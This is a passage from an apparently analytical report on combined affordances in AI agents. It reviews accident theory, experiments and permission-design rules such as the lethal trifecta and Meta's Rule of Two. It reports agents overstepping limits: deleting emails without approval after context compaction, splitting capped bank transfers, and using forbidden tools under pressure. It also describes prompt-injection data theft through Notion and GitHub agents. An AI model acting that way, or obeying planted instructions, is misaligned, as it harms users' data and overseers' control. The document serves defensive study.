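If the analyst leaves out the rule in the three-item example, the closure of {*u*₁, *u*₂} is just {*u*₁, *u*₂}, and the unsafe configuration passes the safety check. Nothing in the calculation shows that a rule is missing. Running the real agent with both capabilities could expose the rule, but only if the test triggers it. If Summer Yue was right about why OpenClaw deleted her mail, weeks of testing in a small inbox never triggered the cause.

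Separate certificates would be more useful if each stated what it assumes about the rest of the system. The certificate for *u*₁ would then read "safe while *u*₂ is absent", and nobody could properly combine it with a certificate for *u*₂. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to three successive layers of safety checks on a single agent, with each layer guaranteeing what the next one assumes. Its example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's instructions and the rules of the home. The second checks whether current conditions allow the plan, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements as it carries out the plan.

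Guarantees of this kind do combine. If each of the three guarantees holds with a probability of 99%, all three hold together with a probability of at least 97%, even if their failures are related, because the probability that at least one fails is at most 3%. Safety evidence about parts can therefore still be useful, although the theorem shows that knowing each part is safe alone isn't enough. Bensalem and colleagues sketch an architecture but haven't tested it. They list as open problems how to extend it to several agents and how to estimate the probabilities from an agent's actual behaviour. The method also requires somebody to know which assumptions to write down, which is much the same problem as knowing the rules.

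That knowledge has a mathematical limit for agents that can run any program. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes a simple agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do something dangerous means predicting whether the first program will finish. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program. Restricting the agent to approved tools doesn't avoid the difficulty if one of them is a code interpreter, because the interpreter can receive the dangerous program as data and run it.

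Real agents have limited time and memory, and Franco and Gershenson show that this makes the question answerable in principle, as long as the tester can recognise a dangerous program. But testing can still take too many observations to be practical. Suppose an agent's context holds *L* entries, each a whole number from 0 to *B*. A tester who can only observe what the agent would do next in a given context may need (*B* + 1)^*L* + *L* − 1 observations to be certain that the agent is safe. With only two possible values and 20 entries, that is 1,048,595 observations. Even if the tester can read the agent's full description, the problem is still hard in the worst case because it is PSPACE-complete, another category with no known fast general method.

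These results concern methods that would have to work for every agent, including ones designed to be difficult. As Franco and Gershenson accept, the results don't rule out proving that one particular agent is safe. If the email assistant can only label, archive and send messages, a careful analyst might well produce a usable list of rules. If the company then adds a tool that runs code, the analyst can still draw the tool as a single item in the hypergraph, but the rules leading out of that item would have to cover everything the code might do.

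## Accident theory: interactive complexity and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated in 1999), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some industrial systems because nobody can foresee all the ways small failures might combine. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often. If AI agents are systems of this kind, retesting after each new affordance would catch the common interactions but could miss the worst ones.

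### Complexity and coupling

Perrow calls an interaction linear if it belongs to the expected sequence of work, or if it is unexpected but easy to see. A crane operator whose cable snaps above a boiler knows what will happen next. An interaction is complex if people didn't plan it or have forgotten it, and can't immediately see or understand it. For example, two parts with no working connection may affect each other because they are close together. Most interactions are linear even in the most complex systems, so complex and linear systems differ in degree.

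A system is tightly coupled when a change in one part quickly and directly affects others. Its steps can't be delayed, their order is fixed, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little spare material or staff. Designers therefore have to plan every buffer and backup in advance, whereas people running a loosely coupled system can often improvise them.

Perrow placed industries on a grid with these two properties as its axes.

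| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly linear** | Most manufacturing | Dams |
| **More complex** | Universities | Nuclear power plants, aircraft |

Lifeclub's summary of the book describes systems that have only one of the two properties. A university's parts interact unpredictably, but if a professor falls ill, it can find a substitute. A dam leaves little room for workarounds, but its parts interact predictably. Perrow expected normal accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity makes a failure hard to understand and tight coupling leaves no time to understand it.

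### Three Mile Island

Perrow's main example is the accident of 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor heated water in a primary loop, which passed the heat to a secondary loop that drove the turbine. Ohio University's *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents* gives this sequence:

1. About a cup of water probably leaked from a seal and caused a false signal. Two pumps in the secondary loop stopped, so the loop no longer carried heat away from the reactor.
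2. Emergency pumps started, but they were pumping against valves that somebody had closed during maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have revealed this, and the operators took eight minutes to find out.
3. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel continued to give off heat. Pressure rose in the primary loop, and a relief valve opened to reduce it.
4. The valve then stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light registered the command to close and not the valve's position.
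5. Cooling water escaped through the valve for 140 minutes. As the pressure fell, some of the remaining water turned to steam, which cools fuel much less well.
6. Other pumps began to flood the core with cold water. The operators reduced this flow because their instruments suggested that the pressurizer, a tank that absorbs shocks in the pipes, was about to fill up. Standard procedure was to prevent that.

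Part of the core melted. Four failures (the stopped pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light) had combined within the first 13 seconds. In capability hypergraph terms, the damage came from a rule that had several inputs and that nobody had written down.

The accident also shows why Perrow distrusted added safety devices. The relief valve, meant to protect the reactor, let the coolant out. The operators then deprived the core of water to protect the pressurizer. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who argued that engineers often add components to keep one fault from disabling several parts at once, but that the added complexity is the main source of such faults.

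The email company could have the same trouble with a second agent that checks outgoing mail. If the checker reads the stranger's message to judge the reply, the same prompt injection may work on it, especially if both agents run on the same model. Suppose each agent fails on 10% of injections. Together they let through 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail on the same ones.

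### Complexity and coupling in an agent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that applying Perrow's theory to an AI deployment requires identifying the relevant interactions. In the email assistant, the interacting parts are the model, the harness, the tools, the memory and any other agents the assistant deals with.

Shared context is one source of complexity. The company's instructions, a stranger's message, old client notes and tool output all reach the model as text in the same context, so any of them can change how the model treats the others. This resembles the physical closeness of parts that Perrow worried about in industrial plants.

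Hidden state is another source of interactive complexity. According to an interview from the Rotman School of Management, operators cannot measure a reactor core's temperature directly, so they rely on indirect indicators. The company's staff are in a similar position if they can read the assistant's log but not the summary the assistant is working from. Even the log can mislead them if it records the assistant's command and not the result, as the light at Three Mile Island did.

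The company's four affordances affect complexity and coupling differently.

| Affordance | Effect on complexity | Effect on coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Sending mail without asking | Opens a route out of the company | Removes the pause in which the user reads the draft |
| Memory | Lets one session affect another weeks later | Little direct effect |
| Overnight runs | Make context compaction more likely | Leave nobody to interrupt |
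| Contact with suppliers' agents | Brings in agents that the company can't inspect | Tightens it if agents act on each other's messages at once |

Trust between agents can also tighten coupling. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that agents may amplify errors when they rely on other agents whose actions are already doing harm.

The company can loosen the coupling again. It can hold outgoing mail in a queue for ten minutes, although this helps only if a person or a program checks the queue. It can let the assistant archive mail but not delete it, so staff can undo a mistake. It can also set a daily spending limit, which caps the loss even if nobody understands what went wrong, though it doesn't slow the assistant down.

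If Perrow is right, it is especially dangerous to combine an affordance that mainly raises complexity, such as memory, with one that mainly tightens coupling, such as overnight runs. The company therefore has a reason to introduce memory while the user still reads every draft, and to remove that review last. Perrow thought that experience and better design had reduced both complexity and coupling in air traffic control. His theory is therefore compatible with learning in steps, as long as people can recover from the early failures.

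### Organisations with few accidents

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts led research on organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids used dangerous technology for long periods with few serious accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises what these "high-reliability organizations" have in common. Their staff study near misses and treat an absence of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They seek out competing explanations for what they observe. Teams practise dealing with surprises, and anyone can halt operations.

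This research also challenges Perrow's argument that complexity requires operators who can act on their own judgment, that tight coupling requires central control, and that an organisation can't fully have both. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) says that high-reliability organisations avoid this conflict by setting goals and safety culture centrally while leaving decisions to the people on the spot.

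Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, doubts that the findings transfer to riskier systems. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that most of the systems studied were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. The staff also had nearly complete knowledge of their technology, which changed slowly. A company that gives its assistant a new affordance every few weeks lacks both that knowledge and that slow pace of change.

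Whether it is safe to let anyone halt operations depends on the system. On an aircraft carrier, the most junior sailor can abort a landing because aborting is almost always safe there. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Pausing an AI assistant while it drafts a reply is harmless, but stopping it halfway through moving a mailbox to a new server could lose mail.

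Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation can't be highly reliable. South Wales Police used face recognition at 15 public events, where it found 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich thinks careful checks by staff could make such a system reliable, but not if it ran on the body camera of an officer facing someone who might be armed. Testing the software alone would not reveal this difference.

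Scott Sagan compared the two schools using near misses in the handling of nuclear weapons. Leveson and colleagues admire his collection of cases but think it can support either school, because a near miss may show that people were lucky or that the defences worked.

### How uneventful steps can mislead

An organisation may also become less careful because nothing has gone wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and developed the idea of the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to see a breach of safety norms as normal. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, and each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable.

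*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are prone to the same process. It attributes this to pressure to release products, false reassurance from past success, internal divisions that keep warnings from decision-makers, and regulators who grow too close to the companies they oversee.

One of the cases in *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is very similar to expanding an agent's powers in steps. Boeing first designed MCAS, a flight-control program for the 737 MAX, to act only in rare situations when the aircraft's nose was pitched steeply upward. It then widened the program's authority and made it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty data. Boeing had told regulators that the system's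 record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety, but the system differed in important ways on the MAX, and Boeing hadn't told pilots about the differences.

Barkett and colleagues chose disasters with unusually full records, and they accept that their cases can't show how often drift ends in disaster. But a clean record can be falsely reassuring even when failures aren't rare. If the email assistant leaks material on 6% of working days, and the days are independent, it has a 29% chance of going 20 working days without a leak. A company that treated one clean month as enough evidence to take the next step would often be wrong. Barkett and colleagues recommend fresh safety evidence for each new generation of systems, which is also the purpose of retesting in cumulative testing.

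### Accidents in which no component fails

Perrow describes accidents that begin with failures, but Leveson and colleagues argue that accidents can also happen when every component works. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during descent, the movement produced a brief false signal, as engineers expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. Each component met its requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how the components would interact, so testing each one more thoroughly against its specification wouldn't have helped.

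In Leveson's systems approach, as Kroll and colleagues describe it, analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, then identify hazards, the conditions that could lead to those losses. They then redesign the system to remove the hazards or add controls that return it to a safe state.

For the email company, one loss would be an outsider obtaining a client's contract. The hazard is a process that reads strangers' mail, has access to contracts and can send messages. If the company has a separate process with no access to contracts read strangers' mail instead, it removes this hazard however an injection is worded. The analyst still has to find every route between the two processes, but doesn't have to predict every attack.

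Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy. Separating components can simplify a system, and some protections don't depend on knowing the cause of an accident. A ship carries lifeboats even though nobody can list every way it might sink. Dulac et al. accept that tightly coupled designs often allow more functions and greater efficiency. The divided assistant, for example, couldn't answer a new correspondent's question by checking a contract.

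Kroll and colleagues argue that using one large model instead of many smaller programs only puts many components, inputs and human decisions inside a single part, without leaving developers fewer interactions to worry about. Good benchmark results for the model are therefore evidence about that part and don't establish that the deployed system is safe.

### Whether the theory can be tested

Perrow's categories are hard to measure. He admitted that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly from its accidents, which would make his theory circular. Leveson and colleagues add that his grid predicts accidents poorly. Nuclear weapons and commercial aircraft are in the most dangerous quarter, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. They also cite accidents at oil refineries and chemical plants, which they count as manufacturing,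 but this is weaker evidence because Perrow uses chemical plants to illustrate tight coupling. Their more serious criticism is that he rated whole industries, even though designs within an industry differ greatly.

Agents are easier to study than reactors because a tester can change one property, keep the rest fixed and run the system thousands of times in a simulation. To avoid circularity, the tester would measure coupling and complexity before looking at any failures. To measure coupling, the tester could record how long people have to cancel or undo an action, and how many more steps the agent takes in that time. To measure complexity, the designers could first list everything that a change to one incoming email might affect. The tester would then make the change, compare many runs with and without it, and count the effects the designers had not listed.

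The next step would be to run four versions of the assistant, with memory on or off and with mail sent either immediately or after a ten-minute hold for checking. Each version would face the same small faults, such as an outdated client address. If Perrow is right, the version with memory and immediate sending should cause more harm than one would expect from the separate effects of those two changes. The excess should also be larger in agents with more unlisted effects. If there is no excess, his theory adds little to what the company could learn by testing the two changes separately.

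This experiment couldn't show that a catastrophe is inevitable, because Perrow's claim sets no time limit for one to happen. Williams and Yampolskiy cite a reply by Shrivastava and colleagues, who argue that inevitability has no practical importance if the expected wait is much longer than the system's working life.

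## Experiments that vary several conditions at once

The simplest experiment on an affordance is to give it to an agent and change nothing else. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, did this with a tool for transferring money in a simulated bank. The bank's rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting larger payments to get around it. Two models received the same requests and rules in three settings. In the first, they had no tools and could only reply in text. In the second, the tool carried out forbidden transfers, and in the third, the software blocked them.

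A fifth of the requests were plain. The others added a complication, such as calling the transfer an internal adjustment or claiming an administrator's authority. Two models each received all 250 requests in three settings, for a total of 1,500 runs. The table gives the share of runs with the tool in which the model made or attempted a forbidden transfer.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
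|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Calls the transfer an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without the tool, Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules. In one published example, a model refused to move $2,000 because of the cap when it didn't have the tool, but sent two payments of $1,000 when it did.

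In Yu and colleagues' results, Mistral broke the rules even when it could only write text, on 2% of the requests that claimed authority and on 18% of both the arithmetic and the emergency requests. This contradicts their claim that both models complied perfectly in that condition. With the tool, Mistral's rate on emergency requests was also 18%. The two emergency figures aren't strictly comparable, because the text figure counts bad advice and the tool figure counts transfers, but there is no sign that the tool made things worse for those requests.

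On the arithmetic requests, Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. Yu and colleagues' inference that blocking hid about half of the unsafe attempts is also doubtful, because they measured completed transfers in the setting where nothing blocked them. The gap may come from counting completed transfers as a share of all 100 runs, when only the 50 without blocking could end in one. If there were 41 completed transfers, they would be 41% of all the runs but 82% of those 50.

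Both models are also old and weak by current standards, so the rates are a poor guide to newer agents. The variation within Mistral's column is more useful because it shows that the effect of even a single affordance can depend heavily on the other test conditions. Mistral's rate was 0% on plain requests but 76% when the request called the transfer an internal adjustment, so a developer who tried the tool only on plain requests would have approved it.

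### Pressure, missing rules and a forbidden action

A factorial experiment varies several conditions at once and runs every combination of them. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, carried one out at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, using a simulated workplace called FORGE-BENCH. They switched three conditions on and off:

- **Pressure.** The instructions added urgency, such as a closing release window, without changing what the agent was allowed to do.
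- **Lost rules.** Partway through the task, the harness replaced the agent's history with a summary that kept the goal and the progress so far but left out the prohibitions.
- **A forbidden action.** After the agent had completed some permitted steps, a tool appeared that could break the rules. The agent never needed it, because a permitted way to finish safely remained open.

Only the last of these is an affordance. An agent can lose the rules during a long run through context compaction, so the experiment comes close to combining a new permission with a longer run. In the mailbox task, for example, the user wanted a list of messages and told the agent to delete nothing until the user had confirmed it. The forbidden tool was the one for deleting messages.

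Five models did six tasks five times under each of the eight combinations, for a total of 1,200 runs. A run counted as a violation only if the agent's action changed the simulated environment, so planning to break a rule did not count. Each cell of this table covers 300 runs, combining those with and without pressure.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
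| **Rules visible** | 0% | 9.33% |
| **Rules left out** | 0% | 55% |

On the additive scale, the interaction is 55 − 9.33 − 0 + 0, or about 45.7 percentage points. Ying and colleagues also report that leaving out the rules raised violations by 22.8 points on average. This average combines no effect in agents that couldn't take the forbidden action with a 45.7-point increase in agents that could.

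### How much of the interaction is surprising

The two zeros were certain before the experiment began, because a violation required a forbidden action and no forbidden action was available in half of the runs. Those 600 runs therefore add nothing to the estimate of the interaction, which is just 55 minus 9.33, the effect of hiding the rules from an agent that can break them.

Almost any permission would give a similar result, for the same reason that the email assistant's memory couldn't leak until the assistant could send mail. Still, a company that tests each change separately and accepts violations in up to 10% of runs would approve both lossy summaries without the forbidden tool (0%) and the tool with the rules in view (9.33%), even though combining lossy summaries with the tool produces violations in 55% of runs.

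Pressure gives a fairer test of interaction because neither level of it guarantees a violation rate of zero. Among runs where the forbidden action was available, pressure raised violations from 49.3% to 60.7% when the rules were missing. The published totals imply that it raised them only from 8.7% to 10% when the rules were visible. That is an interaction of about 10 points, although with 150 runs behind each rate it could easily be chance. There is hardly any interaction in relative terms, since pressure multiplied the rate by 1.23 when the rules were missing and by 1.15 when they were visible. When the rules were missing, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose by 26.6 points under pressure, while MiniMax M2.7's fell by 6.7.

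The 9.33% figure also needs qualifying because all 28 violations of visible rules must have come from one task. In that task, the agent had to recover a software file using only its own team's resources and report failure if that didn't work. DeepSeek and MiniMax broke this rule in half of all their runs at the task, which was every run where a violation was possible. Their violations with the rule visible, plus those by GPT-5.6 Luna that can't have come from runs with the rule missing, account for all 28. Agents therefore broke the rule in 28 of 50 runs when it was visible and in all 50 when it was missing. On the other five tasks, they broke visible rules in 0% of runs and missing rules in 46%.

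### Putting the rules back

Ying and colleagues next tried ten new tasks, including customer refunds, account suspensions and database changes. They used only the most dangerous combination, with pressure on, rules missing and a forbidden action available. Agents broke the rules in 62% of 250 runs. The rate ranged from 30% to 92% across models and from 20% to 100% across tasks.

They then repeated all 250 runs with the original instructions in view throughout. The runs still included the pressure and the forbidden tool, but violations fell to 0%.

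That comparison changed two things, because the agents with missing rules had also lost their full history. A further test on four of the tasks separated the two changes. Agents working from a summary that kept the rules broke them in none of 100 runs, so shortening the history alone caused no violations. Agents working from a summary without the rules broke them in 87% of runs. That figure reuses earlier runs from the four tasks with the highest violation rates, so it doesn't show the typical effect of compaction that drops the rules.

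These results also support expanding an agent's powers in steps. On the ten new tasks, one repair removed the combined risk and let the agents keep the tool. A developer who granted the tool and then retested the whole configuration, with the rules missing, would almost certainly have noticed the problem, because if a configuration fails in 55% of runs, five independent runs have only about a 2% chance of showing no failure.

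However, real compaction doesn't always lose the rules. The researchers deliberately removed them in a simulation, so they measured what agents do after a loss, not how often one happens. If a harness lost the rules in one run out of ten, agents would break them in about 4.6% of runs on the five tasks with rates of 0% and 46%. A tester would then need 64 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. If the runs were too short for compaction, the tester wouldn't see these violations however many runs they did.

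The summaries also made the forbidden action look attractive. In one task, the operator had asked the agent to plan a return to an earlier version of a website's software, but not to carry it out. The summary gave the goal as recovering the service and added that "a direct rollback target is available". An agent that read this and went ahead acted fairly reasonably, given the information it had. With the same goal and the rules restored, it asked the release owner first. Chen found that models took forbidden actions in 47% of runs when nobody had ever stated the rule, which suggests that many of these violations are what agents do by default.

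In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a model write the summaries itself. Motivated by Summer Yue's account of her inbox, they asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until told. The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary omitted the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails without approval in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions in which the summary kept the instruction (8%).

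The repair worked less well for Wang and colleagues. When they restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, unapproved deletions fell but still occurred in 13 of 100 sessions. This may be because the summaries stayed the same, and at least one described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, which conflicts with an instruction to wait. In other tests, a separate program collected the user's constraints and attached them to each summary. More than 90% of the constraints survived, and models complied with them in 93% to 96% of cases. Developers still need to test this kind of repair in the harness where they will use it, because the same idea eliminated violations in two studies but not in this one.

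### How longer runs add risk

A longer run raises risk even if no single step becomes more dangerous. If each step independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 0.1% risk per step gives about a 1% chance over 10 steps and 63% over 1,000. A developer who watches 100 runs of 10 steps each has a 37% chance of seeing no failures, and could then allow a run of 1,000 steps that will probably include a failure.

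Now suppose that a new tool doubles the risk of each step.

| Risk per step | 10 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 86% |

The tool adds 1 percentage point to the failure rate of a short run and 23 points to that of a long one, so the two affordances have an interaction of 22 points. Anyone who knew the risk per step could have predicted this, and the same arithmetic applies to memory or any other affordance that changes that risk. But a developer can't measure a risk of 0.1% per step from a handful of short runs.

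Steps in real runs are rarely independent, and their risk isn't constant, because compaction concentrates it at particular moments. In one of Chen's experiments, the violation rate rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. A constant chance of about 32% per round that a compliant session becomes a violating one would produce the same total. On that pattern, a run that stops just before its first compaction avoids this risk, while one that continues just past it has about a 32% chance of a violation.

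Newer models doing realistic work show a different pattern. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing from the summary after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. If every rule had a one-third chance of disappearing at each compaction, fewer than 2% would survive ten, but about a third did. Some rules evidently survive better than others, so extrapolating from the first compaction would greatly overstate later losses.

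A tester who looked only at the agents' scores could have missed the loss. Compacting early or late made no measurable difference to how Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed on three sets of tasks. Salle and colleagues explain that agents can recover most forgotten details by rereading their own files, but the rules often exist only in the conversation. In records of real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

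Run length also affects which dangers an agent meets. In *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) found that agents failed 35% to 49% of tasks before reaching a point where they could do harm, often because they couldn't log in or navigate a website. Part of their apparent safety therefore came from incompetence. An agent that works for longer or runs on a better model will reach more of these points.

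In the Tencent experiment, the forbidden tool also appeared only after the agent had made progress. A long run can therefore create both dangerous conditions, a missing rule and an opportunity to break it. If each condition had a 10% chance of arising in a short run and a 50% chance in a long one, and the two were independent, both would arise in 1% of short runs and 25% of long ones.

### Small effects and null results

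Not every crossed experiment finds a dangerous combination. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models, both directly and in three kinds of harness, for bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two of the harnesses each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Gringras had decided in advance to count differences within 2 points as equivalent, and tested whether the effects fell inside that range. This is better evidence that an effect is small than failing to detect a large one.

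The third harness lowered the score by 7.3 points. It split each question among several copies of the model, and this usually hid the multiple-choice options from them. Effects also differed widely between models. On the sycophancy test, this harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so an average effect near zero would be weak reassurance about any one model. These harnesses changed how models answered questions but gave them no new way to cause harm, so even the two null results don't show that permissions and memory combine safely.

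*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports a weaker null result from 91 matched pairs of scenarios. Agents exceeded their authority in 17.9% of cases that involved direct harm and 20.8% of those that didn't. If harm made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 12% of the time, so the experiment can't establish whether agents are slightly more careful when direct harm is involved.

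Combining conditions can also make agents less active. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) crossed three components of an instruction, and six of the seven models in its main comparison called tools least often when all three were present. The components were pieces of text rather than affordances, but the result is a reason not to assume that every addition changes behaviour in the same direction.

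Chen's study tested GLM and DeepSeek with their own and each other's summaries. The model and the summaries interacted strongly on an additive scale but hardly at all on a multiplicative one. GLM's violation rate was 7% with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's, while DeepSeek's rate was 13% with GLM's summaries and 93% with its own. Adding the separate effects of changing the model and changing the summaries to GLM's 7% predicts a rate of 59% for DeepSeek with its own summaries, far below the actual 93%. Multiplying the effects predicts 98%, which is close. Each rate comes from only 15 runs, so the agreement may be partly luck. If it held up in larger tests, developers could predict some combinations from separate tests by multiplying the effects.

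None of these experiments crosses permissions, memory, run length and contact with other agents in one design. The number of runs needn't prevent such an experiment. Ying and colleagues used 150 runs for each of their eight combinations. At that rate, all 16 on-or-off configurations of four affordances would take 2,400 runs, twice as many as their main experiment, and three settings for each affordance would take 12,150. The long runs would cost the most, since each would have to continue past several compactions to show what happens to the rules.

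## Permission combinations and information-flow control

Developers can find a dangerous combination of permissions by experiment only if they run it. If they can describe the combination in advance, they can write a rule that excludes every configuration containing it, without testing each one. The best-known such description comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection".

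### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent three things: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the content that gets the agent to fetch the data and send it to the attacker. This works because the model can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the attacker's.

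An inbox supplies two of the three, since it holds private correspondence and anyone can write to it. The company's email assistant therefore has all three once it can send mail by itself. The trifecta is a minimal unsafe set in the terms of the proof above, because removing any one of the three stops the theft.

The security expert Bruce Schneier described how an attacker could use a Notion AI agent to steal a company's client list in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, published in September 2025, soon after Notion added agents to its workplace software. The agent could open a PDF written by an outsider, read the client list in the company's workspace and search the web. Hidden text in the PDF could make the agent copy the list into a search query sent to the attacker's server. Schneier presents this as a weakness in the product and doesn't report any victims.

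None of these permissions would leak the list on its own. Every web search query sends text out of the system, but a reviewer approving the permissions one at a time might have worried least about search because it sounds read-only.

A developer can also grant the whole trifecta with a single tool. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read private code, publish proposed changes, and read public bug reports, which anyone can file.

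Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found leaks like these. Vendors fixed most of them quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. They can't do this for users who assemble their own agents from different suppliers' tools. Willison distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the message. If each of 20 differently worded messages had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be about 64%.

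### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. It gives an agent's possible properties these letters:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's "sending information out" because it also covers actions such as deleting a file. An agent may have at most two of the three properties in a session, and a new session begins with an empty context. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent must not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable way to check them.

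Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant much like the company's.

| Properties kept | What the developer restricts |
|---|---|
| A and B | The assistant sends new mail only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft |
| A and C | The assistant has no access to sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment |
| B and C | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders |

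An agent can also switch pairs during a session. It might start by browsing the web with properties A and C, then permanently lose the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. This prevents data theft because an attack requires the agent to read the malicious text, reach the private data and then send it, in that order.

The rule greatly reduces the testing needed. Thirty tools can form more than a billion sets, but a developer only has to answer three yes-or-no questions about each tool, 90 in total. Any set whose tools together have all three properties needs supervision, even if nobody has tested it.

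Meta says the rule isn't meant to prevent an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or less serious effects of prompt injection, such as false information in a reply. It also says a design that follows the rule can still fail if the user approves a warning without reading it, and that the rule fits background work poorly because nobody is there to approve anything. The company's overnight runs are background work, so they would need either a restriction on one property or an automated check good enough to replace the user.

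### Whether any two are safe

Meta's diagram originally marked each pair as safe. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objects to that label for A and C, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. For example, if the public enquiries assistant described earlier could also send mail, a stranger's message could make it insult everyone who had written in. Meta has since changed the label.

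An agent with B and C can do damage without an attacker, as Summer Yue's agent did when it deleted her mail. Limiting the agent to messages from trusted senders also helps less than it seems to, because a colleague may forward a stranger's message.

When an agent has A and B, the main difficulty is making sure it lacks C. The Notion agent, for example, could leak data through a search tool even if a human approved all outgoing mail. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that approving a message doesn't prevent disclosure through another path the agent is allowed to use. Even if every route is closed, a malicious email can still distort the summary the user reads.

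So no pair is safe against every attack. The rule does block one serious attack, the theft of private data by a stranger, but only if each session starts with nothing carried over from earlier ones, which isn't true of an assistant that keeps notes between sessions.

The rule also doesn't distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones. An assistant that reads clients' mail, looks up contracts and sends replies has all three properties, so it needs supervision even when its user asks for something harmless. To tell the two apart, the software has to track what information goes into each action.

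### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control labels data by source and sensitivity and blocks actions that would send it where its labels forbid. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' behaviour, places current work on agents in a tradition that goes back to the computer scientist Dorothy Denning in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Microsoft's researchers use.

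Each piece of data gets two labels. The first records trust, marking the data as untrusted if an outsider could have written or altered it and as trusted otherwise. The second records secrecy by listing the people who may read the data.

When software combines two pieces of data, the label on the result includes the restrictions from both. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and anything made from two documents may be read only by people allowed to read both. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carol may read one document, and Ben, Carol and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both. In symbols, data *z* made from *x* and *y* has the label ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*), where ⊔, called the join, gives the least strict label that is at least as strict as both.

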